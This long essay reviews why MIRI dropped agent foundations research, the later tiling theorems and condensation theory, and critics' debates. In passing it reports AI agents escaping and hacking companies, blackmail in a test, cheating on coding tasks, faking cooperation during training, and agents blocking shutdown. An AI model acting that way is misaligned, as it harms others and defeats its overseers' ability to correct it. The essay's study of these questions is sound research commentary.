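Concern about AI grew sharply in 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI got loose on the internet and hacked other companies. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in the sceptical article *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen also reports that days later Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy when it reviewed MIRI in 2016 and now runs Anthropic, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development. MIRI reports that more than a thousand employees of AI companies also called for a possible slowdown.

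Governments began to discuss the subject at the highest level. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that it came up that month at the United Nations and during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei on 30 November calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, who favours a pause, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement with China.

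So far MIRI seems to have been right that people would listen, but it has not achieved the halt it wanted. Executives and heads of state now discuss slowing AI down, which few people would have expected in 2022. MIRI probably contributed to this, though the rogue agents and the warnings from inside the companies would have alarmed people without it. Thiergart's doubts about quick regulatory success also look sound, since almost three years later no government has agreed to stop. There is also less time left. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes, and thinks lobbying the US federal government is promising only after an incident about ten times worse than the summer's. If Jurkovic is right, MIRI had good reason to doubt that its theory would be ready in time, but a treaty may not be ready in time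 either. Turning to policy was a reasonable bet in 2024 and looks better now. The case for dropping the theory team is weaker, because MIRI could probably have hosted a separately funded group without giving up its campaign.

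## What has agent foundations research produced since it left MIRI?

MIRI's leaders stopped supporting agent foundations because they thought it was too slow. Since June 2024, researchers from the former team have published a new mathematical theory of concepts and what seem to be the first tiling theorems for updateless decision theory. Both depend on strong assumptions, and developers can't yet use either to make a real AI system safer. The field is still very small, but several of its best-known researchers are working together again.

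### Where the researchers went

The team had no new organisation ready to join when it left MIRI. An outsider who was helping the researchers find a fiscal sponsor wrote in the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter that they had not settled on a leadership structure or a shared agenda. The commenter expected them to work as individuals under an umbrella organisation at first.

According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), public donations and grants paid for his research in 2025 and 2026, and in January 2026 he began raising money for 2027. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, lists him in its profile *Abram Demski* as a research scientist at the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE). In 2026 AFFINE brought thirty fellows to the Czech Republic for its first seminar, where Demski was one of the mentors. Its three organisers then applied for two months'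 pay at the minimum wage to prepare another event.

That year the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants of $37,000 and $166,000 for AFFINE's technical research, with money from Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The two grants total about 2% of the $10 million that Moskovitz gave MIRI after its 2025 fundraiser.

Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat have also regrouped at an organisation called Resolution, in a new team with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team and plan to recruit more researchers. His case for the work, which resembles the one Soares and Fallenstein made in 2014, is that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen and design for them, but people who build AI can't.

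Soares counted three to six people doing research of this kind in 2022 and wanted fifty. Resolution's team of five is within that range. A neighbouring approach, Wentworth's work on whether different minds form the same concepts, is about as small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it and lists Eisenstat among them, so the groups overlap. These estimates are rough. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) is, by its own account, based on only about an hour's work per entry.

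In a separate programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy looks for guarantees about agents that have to learn how their world works. Demski argues in *Coherent care* (2026) that decision theorists will need such guarantees too if they stop assuming that an agent already understands its situation.

The theorists also have a conference, ILIAD, where Demski presented papers in 2024 and 2025. MIRI still does some technical work too. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba describes returning to the technical side after the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which surprised a reader who thought MIRI had put all its hopes in a pause. Agent foundations research seems to have moved outside MIRI more than it has shrunk, but it has not grown into the field that Soares wanted.

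### When does an agent trust its later self?

An AI that can rewrite itself might remove its own safeguards. MIRI's early work on this problem ran into the Löbian obstacle. In 2013 Armstrong noticed that the obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but he did not prove that such agents would choose not to rewrite themselves. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried to fill this gap in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Demski had drafted the paper in 2024, before Hsia and Rapoport joined him, so some of the work may date from his time at MIRI.

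In their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The definition covers a single agent at different times, a person deciding whether to rely on an AI, and an AI deciding whether to interfere with a person who wants to shut it down.

The theorems are about updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed in 2009. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks an agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads loses $10 by paying, so under the standard theories it refuses. Before the toss, however, committing to pay is worth $45 on average, so an agent that follows a standard theory would want to rewrite itself in advance so that it would pay. An agent that follows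 UDT does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays and has no need to rewrite itself.

An agent using one version of UDT chooses a complete policy at the start, covering every situation it might meet. Demski and colleagues prove in a few lines that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks. They found the result unsatisfying because a real agent has to work things out as it goes. This agent makes every decision in one enormous calculation, so it has no later self whose thinking it must trust.

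The other version chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, someone might ask the agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice and ask again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5 and a mixed pair earns nothing. If the agent thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red the other time, it will press red, and it may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a good reason to rewrite itself, so a tiling theorem for this version has to assume that the agent does not face such problems.

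The main theorem makes five assumptions:

- Forcing a later action by self-modification is worth exactly as much as only pretending to modify oneself and then taking that action anyway.
- Each modification changes the agent's response to one situation and can't set off further modifications.
- The agent knows that it will follow UDT, though it may not know which actions UDT will recommend.
- The agent's best choice in one situation is also part of the best combination of choices across any two situations.
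- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option available, even before it knows which option that is.

In the proof, the agent considers a modification that would force it to take a certain action later. This can't be worth more to the agent than staying unmodified and choosing the same action. The agent expects to do at least that well if it chooses freely, so it gains nothing from the modification.

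Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption demands a lot. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They had wanted a theorem about trusting a mind one can't predict, but this assumption almost requires the agent to predict how well that mind will do. They also call the limit on modifications severe. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in a vast number of situations at once.

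The conclusion is also limited. An agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself might still do so if it is indifferent, much as Thornley's agents may block a shutdown button that happens to be in the way. The theorem applies equally to agents with harmful goals, so although it might one day help developers keep a safe agent safe, they would first have to build one.

The agent in the theorem also reasons about its own beliefs far better than any real one could. Demski and colleagues want to use logical induction to describe a more limited agent, but this is hard to combine with UDT. Under logical induction, an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has not had time to think, so an agent that did whatever its earliest self would have wanted would be following a nearly random opinion. Eisenstat has found a way around one technical part of the problem. Demski and colleagues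 conjecture that further conditions would yield a better theorem, though they expect it to be "still woefully unrealistic".

Progress since then has been gradual. The first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he called an incremental improvement, allows for the possibility that any action can disrupt the agent's thinking. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the chess-like assumption, so the agent can misjudge its later choices as long as its average error shrinks to zero as it learns. In *Coherent care*, Demski wrote that he had many ideas for his next theorem but that narrowing them down to an achievable step "has been difficult". According to MATS, he wants to have one logical inductor represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another represent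 progress by AI, and ask when one should trust the other. This is closer to the question that matters for safety, but it leaves UDT aside for now.

Anyone can check these proofs, unlike the tiling result Soares announced in 2018. But Yudkowsky and a colleague had described the tiling problem by 2013, and twelve years later its solution still covered only an agent that nobody could build. That supports the complaint by MIRI's leaders that progress was too slow.

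### Would two minds form the same concepts?

An AI may think in concepts that don't match human ones, which creates a problem like that of Soares's diamond-making computer for anyone who wants the AI to pursue a human goal. Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) gives conditions under which two minds that organise the same information will arrive at corresponding concepts.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an imaginary information desk. Visitors arrive with several questions at once, and the clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. The clerks must fetch every notebook with a relevant label, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Giving differential equations their own notebook helps, because a clerk who needs them for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics then fetches them only once.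 Condensation therefore favours a library with meaningful parts, whereas ordinary data compression minimises the length of the whole file and may turn it into an unreadable jumble.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example in which a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Recording the topic takes one bit, and so does recording each word once the topic is known. The table shows how many bits someone has to read to answer questions about different words, depending on where the topic is stored.

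| Question | Fewest bits possible | Topic repeated with every word | Topic stored once for all three words | Topic stored once for words 2 and 3, repeated with word 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement that stores the topic once for all three words reaches the minimum for every question. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a perfect condensation. He proved that if two perfect condensations describe the same data, a concept in one, together with all the more general concepts above it, exactly determines the corresponding group of concepts in the other. Another theorem covers nearly perfect condensations, where some of the information may be stored in neighbouring concepts.

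Perfect condensations are rare. Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* that each observation must be enough on its own to identify every general concept that bears on it. In Kirchner's example, any one word reveals the topic. If "crane" were on both lists, as a bird and as a machine, someone who saw it could not tell which topic the coin had picked, so no perfect condensation would exist.

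Gillen and Chiang also compared the theory with Wentworth's, in which a natural latent is a piece of information that many observations share. They showed how to build a condensation from a natural latent, and how to get natural latents, sometimes of a weaker kind, from a condensation. Wentworth's theorem about agreement is a special case of Eisenstat's, which can also handle many concepts at different levels. The two researchers had somewhat different aims and still arrived at closely related mathematics, which is encouraging, although they belong to the same small community and knew of each other's work.

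### How far is condensation from real AI systems?

Eisenstat has tried to relax the conditions so that the theory applies to more kinds of data. The worked example in his *Research directions in condensation* (2026) is a set of biased dice. Each observation might be the sum of two rolls, and the hidden concepts are the dice's biases. With enough observations, two people who organise them well should both arrive at the biases. Eisenstat would like examples that are "a bit less artificial".

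Pictures are harder for the theory, which works best when the large features can be worked out without looking closely at the small ones. A person looking at a tree might have one concept for its rough position and others for its branches, but the tree has structure at many scales, with no clear gap between them. Eisenstat suspects that the colours in an ordinary visual scene will often fail to meet his present conditions. He has looked at random walks, which have the same difficulty, and expects that each concept in one system will correspond to a few in another, which is a weaker kind of agreement.

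Demski, who is enthusiastic about the theory, still doubts that it is a good model of thinking. The theory counts the effort of fetching information but not the effort of computing with it. The rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a relevant label also seems artificial to him, and hard to justify except by the theorems it makes possible. One reader of his review complained that mathematical theories of alignment start out too general to prove much, then need questionable assumptions that narrow the results in ways that are easy to misread. This complaint applies to both condensation and the tiling theorems, though Eisenstat and Demski have at least listed many of the assumptions that trouble them.

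Kirchner made a first attempt to apply the theory to language models. Eisenstat's paper defines what makes a set of concepts good but gives no method for finding one, so Kirchner used existing tools to extract features from a model's internal activity and scored the results. The tools included a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are usually inactive, and principal component analysis, an older statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Kirchner also scored random features as a control.

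On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". But principal component analysis did clearly best on a task in which the model had to recognise a repeated word. The shared concept was the identity of that word, out of 50 possibilities, and the sparse autoencoder split it into narrow features such as "word 1 is gym". On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing every word separately.

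These results suggest the score measures something real about how well a set of features fits the data. They don't test Eisenstat's main claim, that two good sets of concepts will agree, and Kirchner called this the biggest gap. Training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the features they learn could test it. Even so, condensation reached its first experiments within about a year of the paper, compared with about ten years for MIRI's work on shutdown.

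In the abstract of his September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) points out that different neural networks already seem to learn partly matching representations, some of which resemble human concepts. He wants to explain why. With an explanation, developers could predict when an AI's concepts will match their own. They would still need a way to make the AI pursue a goal stated in those concepts, which the theory does not offer. Demski nevertheless puts most of his hope in the theory. He thinks it might soon help researchers define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that still applies if an AI changes how it describes the world.

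### Could AI make the theory faster?

In 2024, an outsider argued for keeping this kind of theory ready for AI to help with. AI systems have since begun to produce proofs for open mathematical problems. If finding proofs were what slowed agent foundations, its past pace would now be a poor guide to its future progress, and MIRI's main reason for ending its support would be much weaker.

The organisers of AFFINE give a different diagnosis in their account of the first seminar: the field lacks adequate concepts of mind, life and values, and has not yet stated its core problems satisfactorily. An AI can't prove a theorem that nobody knows how to state. In 2013 MIRI distinguished philosophy problems of this kind from math problems, and AI has so far shown its strength mainly on math problems.

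The recent work mostly supports AFFINE. The main proof in *Understanding Trust* is only about a page long, and its assumptions make the result unrealistic. Eisenstat writes that he can already prove theorems about approximate agreement but needs a better idea of where they apply. AI could still save time by quickly testing many candidate assumptions and discarding the unproductive ones. Demski's trouble choosing his next theorem suggests that this would be useful, but someone would still have to judge which of the remaining theorems apply to real minds.

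## Are these decisions evidence that foundational theory was the wrong approach?

These decisions are weak evidence that foundational theory was the wrong approach. From 2020 on, MIRI cut back research mainly because it was going too slowly, and leaders who expected AGI soon would have dropped a sound but slow theory almost as readily as a mistaken one. People explain the decisions in four ways: theory was the wrong approach, it was right but too slow, it was right but badly carried out, or MIRI's leaders acted on beliefs they had held all along, whatever the research produced.

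### The reasons MIRI gave

The table lists MIRI's main statements. The last comes from an end-of-year update in which MIRI (2024) looked back on its technical research.

| Date | Programme concerned | Ground given |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | The 2017 programme, alongside agent foundations | MIRI thought that an AGI built on the same principles as existing systems would be too opaque to align. |
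| December 2020 | The 2017 programme | The work was too slow for the time left. MIRI did not know whether to blame its own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. |
| April 2022 | The whole field | Yudkowsky wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard", as Kraus quotes him. |
| January 2024 | All technical alignment research | MIRI thought progress would probably come too late, and that governments had become more likely to act. |
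| June 2024 | Agent foundations | AI was advancing quickly, and the leaders of MIRI doubted that significant results would come in time. |
| December 2024 | Alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere | MIRI said that the work had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". |

MIRI does not call theory the wrong kind of research in any of these statements. It raised the possibility of a flawed theory once, in 2020, when discussing the unpublished theory behind the 2017 programme.

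MIRI had reason to be kind to respected colleagues who were leaving, so its silence about faults in agent foundations doesn't prove that its leaders saw none. But anyone who cites the team's departure as a verdict against the theory is adding a claim that MIRI did not make.

### Was theory the wrong approach?

The argument that foundational theory was the wrong approach has three premises: a theory of idealised agents helps only if real AI systems resemble those agents; the systems that companies build do not resemble them; and the people who knew the theory best gave it up, presumably because they had noticed this. According to a researcher whom MIRI used to pay, many people concluded from MIRI's apparent admission of defeat that all such approaches were doomed.

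One critic supports the claim about real systems by listing three assumptions that agent foundations seems to have made before language models existed. The first is that an AI's decision procedure can be separated from its picture of the world and attached to another. The second is that the procedure is much simpler than the picture, and simple enough for people to understand. The third is that AI comes closer to an ideal decision theory as it grows more powerful. The critic points out that in a language model, a single network does everything. It learns ideas such as causality during training and stores them in the same tangled way as everything else. Larger models are harder to understand and show no sign of settling on a simple procedure.

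This describes present models well, and it is a serious problem for any plan to extract an AI's decision theory and check it. It matters less for logical induction, which sets a standard for beliefs and doesn't require an AI to store its decision procedure separately. The claim about ideal decision theory also concerns systems far more capable than today's, so evidence from present models can't settle it.

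A commenter on *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo's history of the alignment field, objected more broadly that intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any such theory would depend on absurd simplifications. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before turning to agent foundations, replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about living things before Darwin. A subject that nobody understands yet looks much like one that is really messy. However, Ngo chose examples where a simple theory did turn up, and he acknowledged that some fields have never found one. His reply shows that the objection isn't decisive, but it gives no reason to expect a simple theory of intelligence.

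MIRI's decisions are relevant to the remaining premise, that the experts gave up, but that premise is largely false. Soares and Yudkowsky stopped supporting agent foundations, but Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat, who were doing the research, continued it elsewhere. Researchers may, however, be too attached to their own subject to judge it fairly.

### Was it right but too slow?

MIRI's own explanation for the change assumes that people need a theory to align superintelligence, that AGI will probably arrive within a decade or so, and that the theory would take much longer at its recent pace. If all of this is true, MIRI had good reason to put its effort elsewhere even if every theorem was sound and useful. Someone who had helped analyse the case for this research gave a similar account of why MIRI stopped. They said that once language models were advancing, MIRI no longer expected to have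 reliable designs ready in time, because clearing up the basic confusions took so long and people turned out to be so wrong about the basics.

The table supports this explanation better than any other, but it shows only what MIRI's leaders believed. Calling research "too slow" implies that it would eventually succeed. Their statements offer no evidence of this, and a programme that will never succeed also looks slow while it is running.

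The pace also depended on the number of researchers. Ngo blames the small size of the field partly on Open Philanthropy. By his figures, in 2017 it gave almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI, eight times its grant to MIRI. He thinks MIRI deserved much more because it understood the danger early. But when MIRI's income grew, it spent much of the increase on the 2017 programme, so nobody knows what a large, well-funded theory team could do.

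More researchers might not have helped much. In 2018 MIRI wrote that stating the alignment problem precisely was "likely to be a serial challenge", because people can't clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. If each step takes two years and depends on the one before, ten steps take twenty years however many people MIRI hires. This is in tension with Soares's hope in 2022 that fifty researchers might need far less than a century, unless one of them happened to find a shorter route.

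In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, argues that MIRI's early plan to build a safe AI itself was bad even if alignment was easy, because a small team working fast and in secret could not have trusted its own checks. He notes that cryptographers have published security proofs for anyone to examine and found years later that an assumption was wrong. He accepts that new evidence about the technical difficulty was the main reason MIRI gave up the plan.

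One person replied, without being sure, that people might have been able to tell in advance that the problem was too hard, because minds are complicated and nobody knew what values are or how intelligence works. If so, MIRI's slow progress confirmed what a careful observer could already have known, and is weaker evidence about the particular theory MIRI pursued.

### Was it right but badly carried out?

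The researcher whom MIRI used to pay thinks that any serious approach to alignment needs mathematical tools for understanding agents, and that MIRI made important progress on them but could have done much more. In this researcher's view, MIRI listened too much to itself and its founders, was too proud to engage properly with earlier research, looked for problems when it should have looked for tools, and was poorly organised. The researcher had avoided saying this while on MIRI's payroll. Christiano also had a low opinion of MIRI's ability to solve ordinary research problems.

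This explanation holds only if the theory is promising, MIRI's methods were poor, and a better team could do much better. MIRI conceded only that its execution may have been poor, and only for the 2017 programme.

Poor execution by particular researchers is unlikely to explain the whole record of agent foundations. One account divides the research at MIRI into three periods: 2001 to 2013, 2014 to 2016, and from 2017 on. Almost all the people changed each time, but each group was trying to understand roughly the same thing. Poor management could still explain the record, since Yudkowsky was there throughout.

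Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, was much more favourable during its 2025 fundraiser. Speaking for himself, he called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk" and said that it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. He was praising the team's influence on other people's thinking, which is compatible with MIRI's admission that the research had achieved little compared with what humanity needed.

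Sabien was also the MIRI employee who told a potential donor that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. He described it as an ambitious project with many people working on a speculative idea. That sounds like the 2017 programme, but MIRI says its engineering-heavy research ran from 2017 to 2020. Sabien may have misremembered the dates or meant a different project, so his remark is not reliable evidence about the 2017 programme.

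Sabien also concluded that projects had a chance only when somebody with a clear vision was in charge, and that small or clearly defined projects succeeded more often than large or vague ones. This somewhat supports the idea that MIRI's largest project suffered from how MIRI ran it. But he also thought MIRI's estimates of a project's chances had been fairly accurate, which is hard to reconcile with Soares's forecasts for the 2017 programme.

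### Were the leaders acting on beliefs they already held?

If MIRI's leaders would have stopped the research regardless of its results, their decisions are not evidence about the research. The argument that they would have stopped anyway is based on evidence that they expected failure before the results came in, and on the claim that the results did little to change their minds.

A commenter on Ngo's history quotes Yudkowsky as saying in an interview, "I did my crying in 2015." The commenter takes this to mean that Yudkowsky had decided by then that superintelligence would arrive before anyone knew how to align it, presumably because of the founding of OpenAI. MIRI had not yet published logical induction or begun the 2017 programme. A reader of MIRI's January 2024 update similarly feared that the institute was "over-anchoring" on its own description of the problem and then concluding that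 further work was doomed.

Dai thinks Yudkowsky is clearly overconfident, particularly in his philosophical positions. A defender in the same discussion replied that people can mistake a choice of plan for confidence. The defender works almost entirely on projects that will take decades to produce results, but is not at all sure that AGI is decades away. Someone who can pursue only one or two plans has to choose, and may look more certain than they are. This is a good reason not to infer too much from how MIRI's leaders spend their time, although Yudkowsky has also stated his pessimism very strongly.

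In its extreme form, this explanation doesn't fit what MIRI did. If the leaders had been certain of failure, they would have had little reason to start a new programme in 2017, hire engineers for it and write in 2018 that success was very possible. They dropped the programme after two years of disappointing results. In 2023 they became more hopeful about policy because the public's reaction surprised them. Dai himself gives Yudkowsky credit for changing his mind, although he thinks the changes took too long. Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up AI, then to build a safe AI that would act on its own judgment, and later to build one limited to particular tasks.

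More plausibly, the leaders set a standard based on how much time they thought was left, then judged the research by it. If they expected AGI in ten years and thought alignment was extremely hard, almost no theory could have met that standard. Although the decision would depend on the research results in principle, they would have almost no effect on it in practice.

### How much can one learn from the fact that MIRI stopped?

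An observation supports one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. Suppose someone initially thinks that exactly one of the first three explanations is true and that all three are equally likely. The figures below are invented and assume that MIRI's leaders were slightly more likely to stop if the theory was wrong than if it was merely slow or badly handled.

| Explanation | Probability before MIRI stopped | Chance that MIRI would stop | Probability after MIRI stopped |
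|---|---|---|---|
| Theory was the wrong approach | 33% | 90% | 36% |
| Right but too slow | 33% | 80% | 32% |
| Right but badly carried out | 33% | 80% | 32% |

The last column is each chance of stopping divided by the sum of all three. For the first explanation this is 0.9 ÷ 2.5, or 36%. The decision raises the probability by only three percentage points, because MIRI would probably have stopped under any of the three explanations.

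Good leaders might repair a badly run project instead of closing it. If the chance that MIRI would stop a badly run project was only 50%, the probability that the theory was mistaken rises to about 41% and the probability of bad execution falls to 23%. The decision is then fair evidence against bad execution, but a mistaken theory is still less likely than not. To conclude otherwise from these starting points, one would have to believe that MIRI would probably have continued with a sound theory that was too slow. MIRI said the opposite in 2020, when it wrote that the field was working under a deadline.

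The fourth explanation is about how the leaders decided, so it can be true alongside any of the other three. If the leaders had an 85% chance of stopping the research under each of those three, their probabilities all stay at 33% and the decision is no evidence for one over another.

### Did MIRI think theory was needed for today's models?

MIRI believed that nobody can align a superintelligence without understanding how minds like it work. People sometimes confuse this with the claim that nobody can improve present models without such an understanding, which MIRI did not make when it set out its research in 2018.

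MIRI wrote then that it was not trying to make existing systems more robust, and that most outsiders would see no practical interest in its work. It also said that people didn't need coherent concepts of "optimization" or "aiming" to reach AGI by trial and error, since evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything. The success of ChatGPT therefore doesn't refute MIRI, because MIRI thought it possible for a company to build a capable and usually polite chatbot without using agent foundations.

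One early contributor, who came up with the main result in a paper on programs that cooperate using proofs, goes further than MIRI did. Commenting on Ngo's history, this person said that agent foundations has little connection to the AIs companies are now developing and is "only" a very enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserves funding. This is a damaging remark from someone who likes the work, but it is about present AI, and MIRI had already conceded much of the point.

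The distinction explains how MIRI could give up its programmes without endorsing experiments on current models. In 2020 MIRI said that losing hope in its own approach had not made it any less pessimistic about the alternatives. If safe AI requires foundational theory, and the theory won't be ready in time, it can be reasonable to turn to policy and ask people not to build the AI. MIRI's move to policy is therefore consistent with its earlier views, but that doesn't show that the theory was necessary.

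Ngo makes a related distinction in the next post of his series, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). Christiano had predicted that developers might reach AGI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and recommended research on aligning that kind of AI. Ngo thinks the prediction has come true but that this doesn't vindicate the research strategy. He argues that both MIRI and Christiano saw a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build AGI from scratch. He wants to use such a theory to align neural networks that developers built without one.

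MIRI was less rigid about this than Ngo suggests. It said in a footnote to its 2018 announcement that the easiest way to build an AGI that people can align might also involve deep learning.

Whether theory was the wrong approach also depends on what the alternatives achieved, including any harm they did. Ngo thinks alignment researchers at AI companies did a great deal to speed up AI. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into the industry.

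Agent foundations did nothing comparable, and Ngo says that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully". But Dai thinks people were lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell well short of working, because if they had almost worked, MIRI might have built something disastrous. Other readers pointed out that a really successful theory of minds would probably speed up AI too, and Ngo admitted that this was a gap in his argument.

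### Collier's charge that the conclusions never changed

Clara Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *More Was Possible* (2025), published in the magazine *Asterisk*. She takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but thinks they fail to change their views when the facts change.

Her main example is how AI is built. In posts from about 2005 to 2008, Yudkowsky imagined AI that programmers would write by hand. He concluded that they would lose control of its values, which would shift as the AI rapidly improved itself. The book is about neural networks that developers train without knowing what goes on inside, and it uses this ignorance as a reason to expect strange values. Collier asks why the method matters so much to the argument if the opposite method led to the same conclusion. She describes the thesis as "selectively permeable to evidence", meaning that it draws on facts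 about current AI only when they support it. She does credit Yudkowsky with admitting that he was wrong to doubt neural networks.

Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Collier had argued that the book depends on AI leaping suddenly from below human ability to far above it, because otherwise people could learn from their mistakes. Harms answered that the book's takeover story deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much. He also denied that Yudkowsky thinks current alignment research is irrelevant, and said it is merely insufficient. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that people have one chance to deflect, where experience with spacecraft is useful but everyone still dies if they miss.

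A commenter answered the charge about technology more directly, arguing that when people expected to write AI by hand, the main difficulties were keeping its goals stable as it learned to think better and avoiding hidden errors in how it searched for answers. Careful design might have solved both, which was the purpose of agent foundations. With deep learning, goals are still hard to keep stable, and developers can also no longer choose them directly. On this account, Yudkowsky did change his conclusion and became more pessimistic. Sabien agreed that the choice between the two technologies had never been crucial to MIRI's case, and thought deep learning had made the problem worse.

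These replies show that MIRI's position is coherent, since a conclusion can survive a change of technology if it has separate support under each. But Collier's suspicion is still reasonable, because one might have expected such a large surprise about how AI works to bring some good news too. For example, language models learn from human writing, which Collier thinks could make their values less alien. Her criticism bears on the theory only indirectly. If Yudkowsky and Soares adjust their views too little, both their earlier enthusiasm for agent foundations and their later loss of hope in it are weaker evidence about whether the theory was the right approach.

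### Arguments from the behaviour of present models

A different group of critics thinks developers can make AI safe by building it, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this case against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

They reject the comparison between training and evolution that MIRI has used since 2018. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing of what the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network, so they think training is more like a person's upbringing than like evolution. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too. They conclude that developers largely get what they train for.

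They also examine six kinds of misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic outbursts. People do all of these things, so the three see no sign of alien motives. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI made its models much more obedient by releasing them and correcting faults. The three expect this to continue, because AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable. They compare AI at those stages to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't take over the world either.

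If they are right, theory may be unnecessary, which would be a stronger objection to agent foundations than anything in MIRI's decisions. One commenter replied that an AI can be dangerous without being alien, since a superintelligent person with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Another argued that some failures, such as pretending to be cooperative during training, may appear only in AI capable enough to carry them out, in which case good behaviour today would be weak evidence about later systems. Sabien said that present models already show the deception and cheating that MIRI had predicted. In 2026, after AI agents had hacked other companies, Ngo found it "pretty bizarre" to say that technical safety work was going surprisingly well.

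Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for predictions that people can test before superintelligence exists. If MIRI counts good behaviour by AI as uninformative and bad behaviour as confirmation, no behaviour could count against its view. But their evidence comes from systems that developers can still correct, so it can't show that correction will work on AI able to resist it. The dispute is about whether people will need a theory, so it isn't evidence about whether MIRI's theory was on the way to being a good one.

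### What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

A detailed account of what went wrong would help most to answer this question. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* notes that Yudkowsky labelled some papers on corrigibility as failures, but says its writer knows of no thorough post-mortem of any approach MIRI tried. A reader of the June 2024 newsletter wanted a post-mortem on the 2013 decision to turn to technical research, as well as the one on agent foundations.

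Suppose, again with invented figures, that such an account had a 60% chance of identifying a basic flaw if theory was the wrong approach and a 20% chance of seeming to identify one if it wasn't. A reported flaw would then raise the probability that theory was the wrong approach from 36% to about 63%, nine times the change from the decision to stop.

If MIRI released the theory behind its 2017 programme and another team succeeded with it, that would suggest MIRI had executed it badly. If several capable teams failed at the same step, the theory would more likely be flawed. Funders could test agent foundations by paying for many more researchers from different backgrounds. If the pace of progress barely changed, that would suggest that the work has to be done one step at a time, or that the problem has no good answer.

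Experiments could test whether the theory describes real AI. For example, researchers might check whether more capable networks make decisions in a way that is easier to separate from the rest of what they know. Alex Altair writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that theorists do few experiments because the phenomenon they study, though real, doesn't depend on what an agent is made of. They work almost entirely with mathematics, and he admits that they are still not sure which mathematical objects are the right ones.

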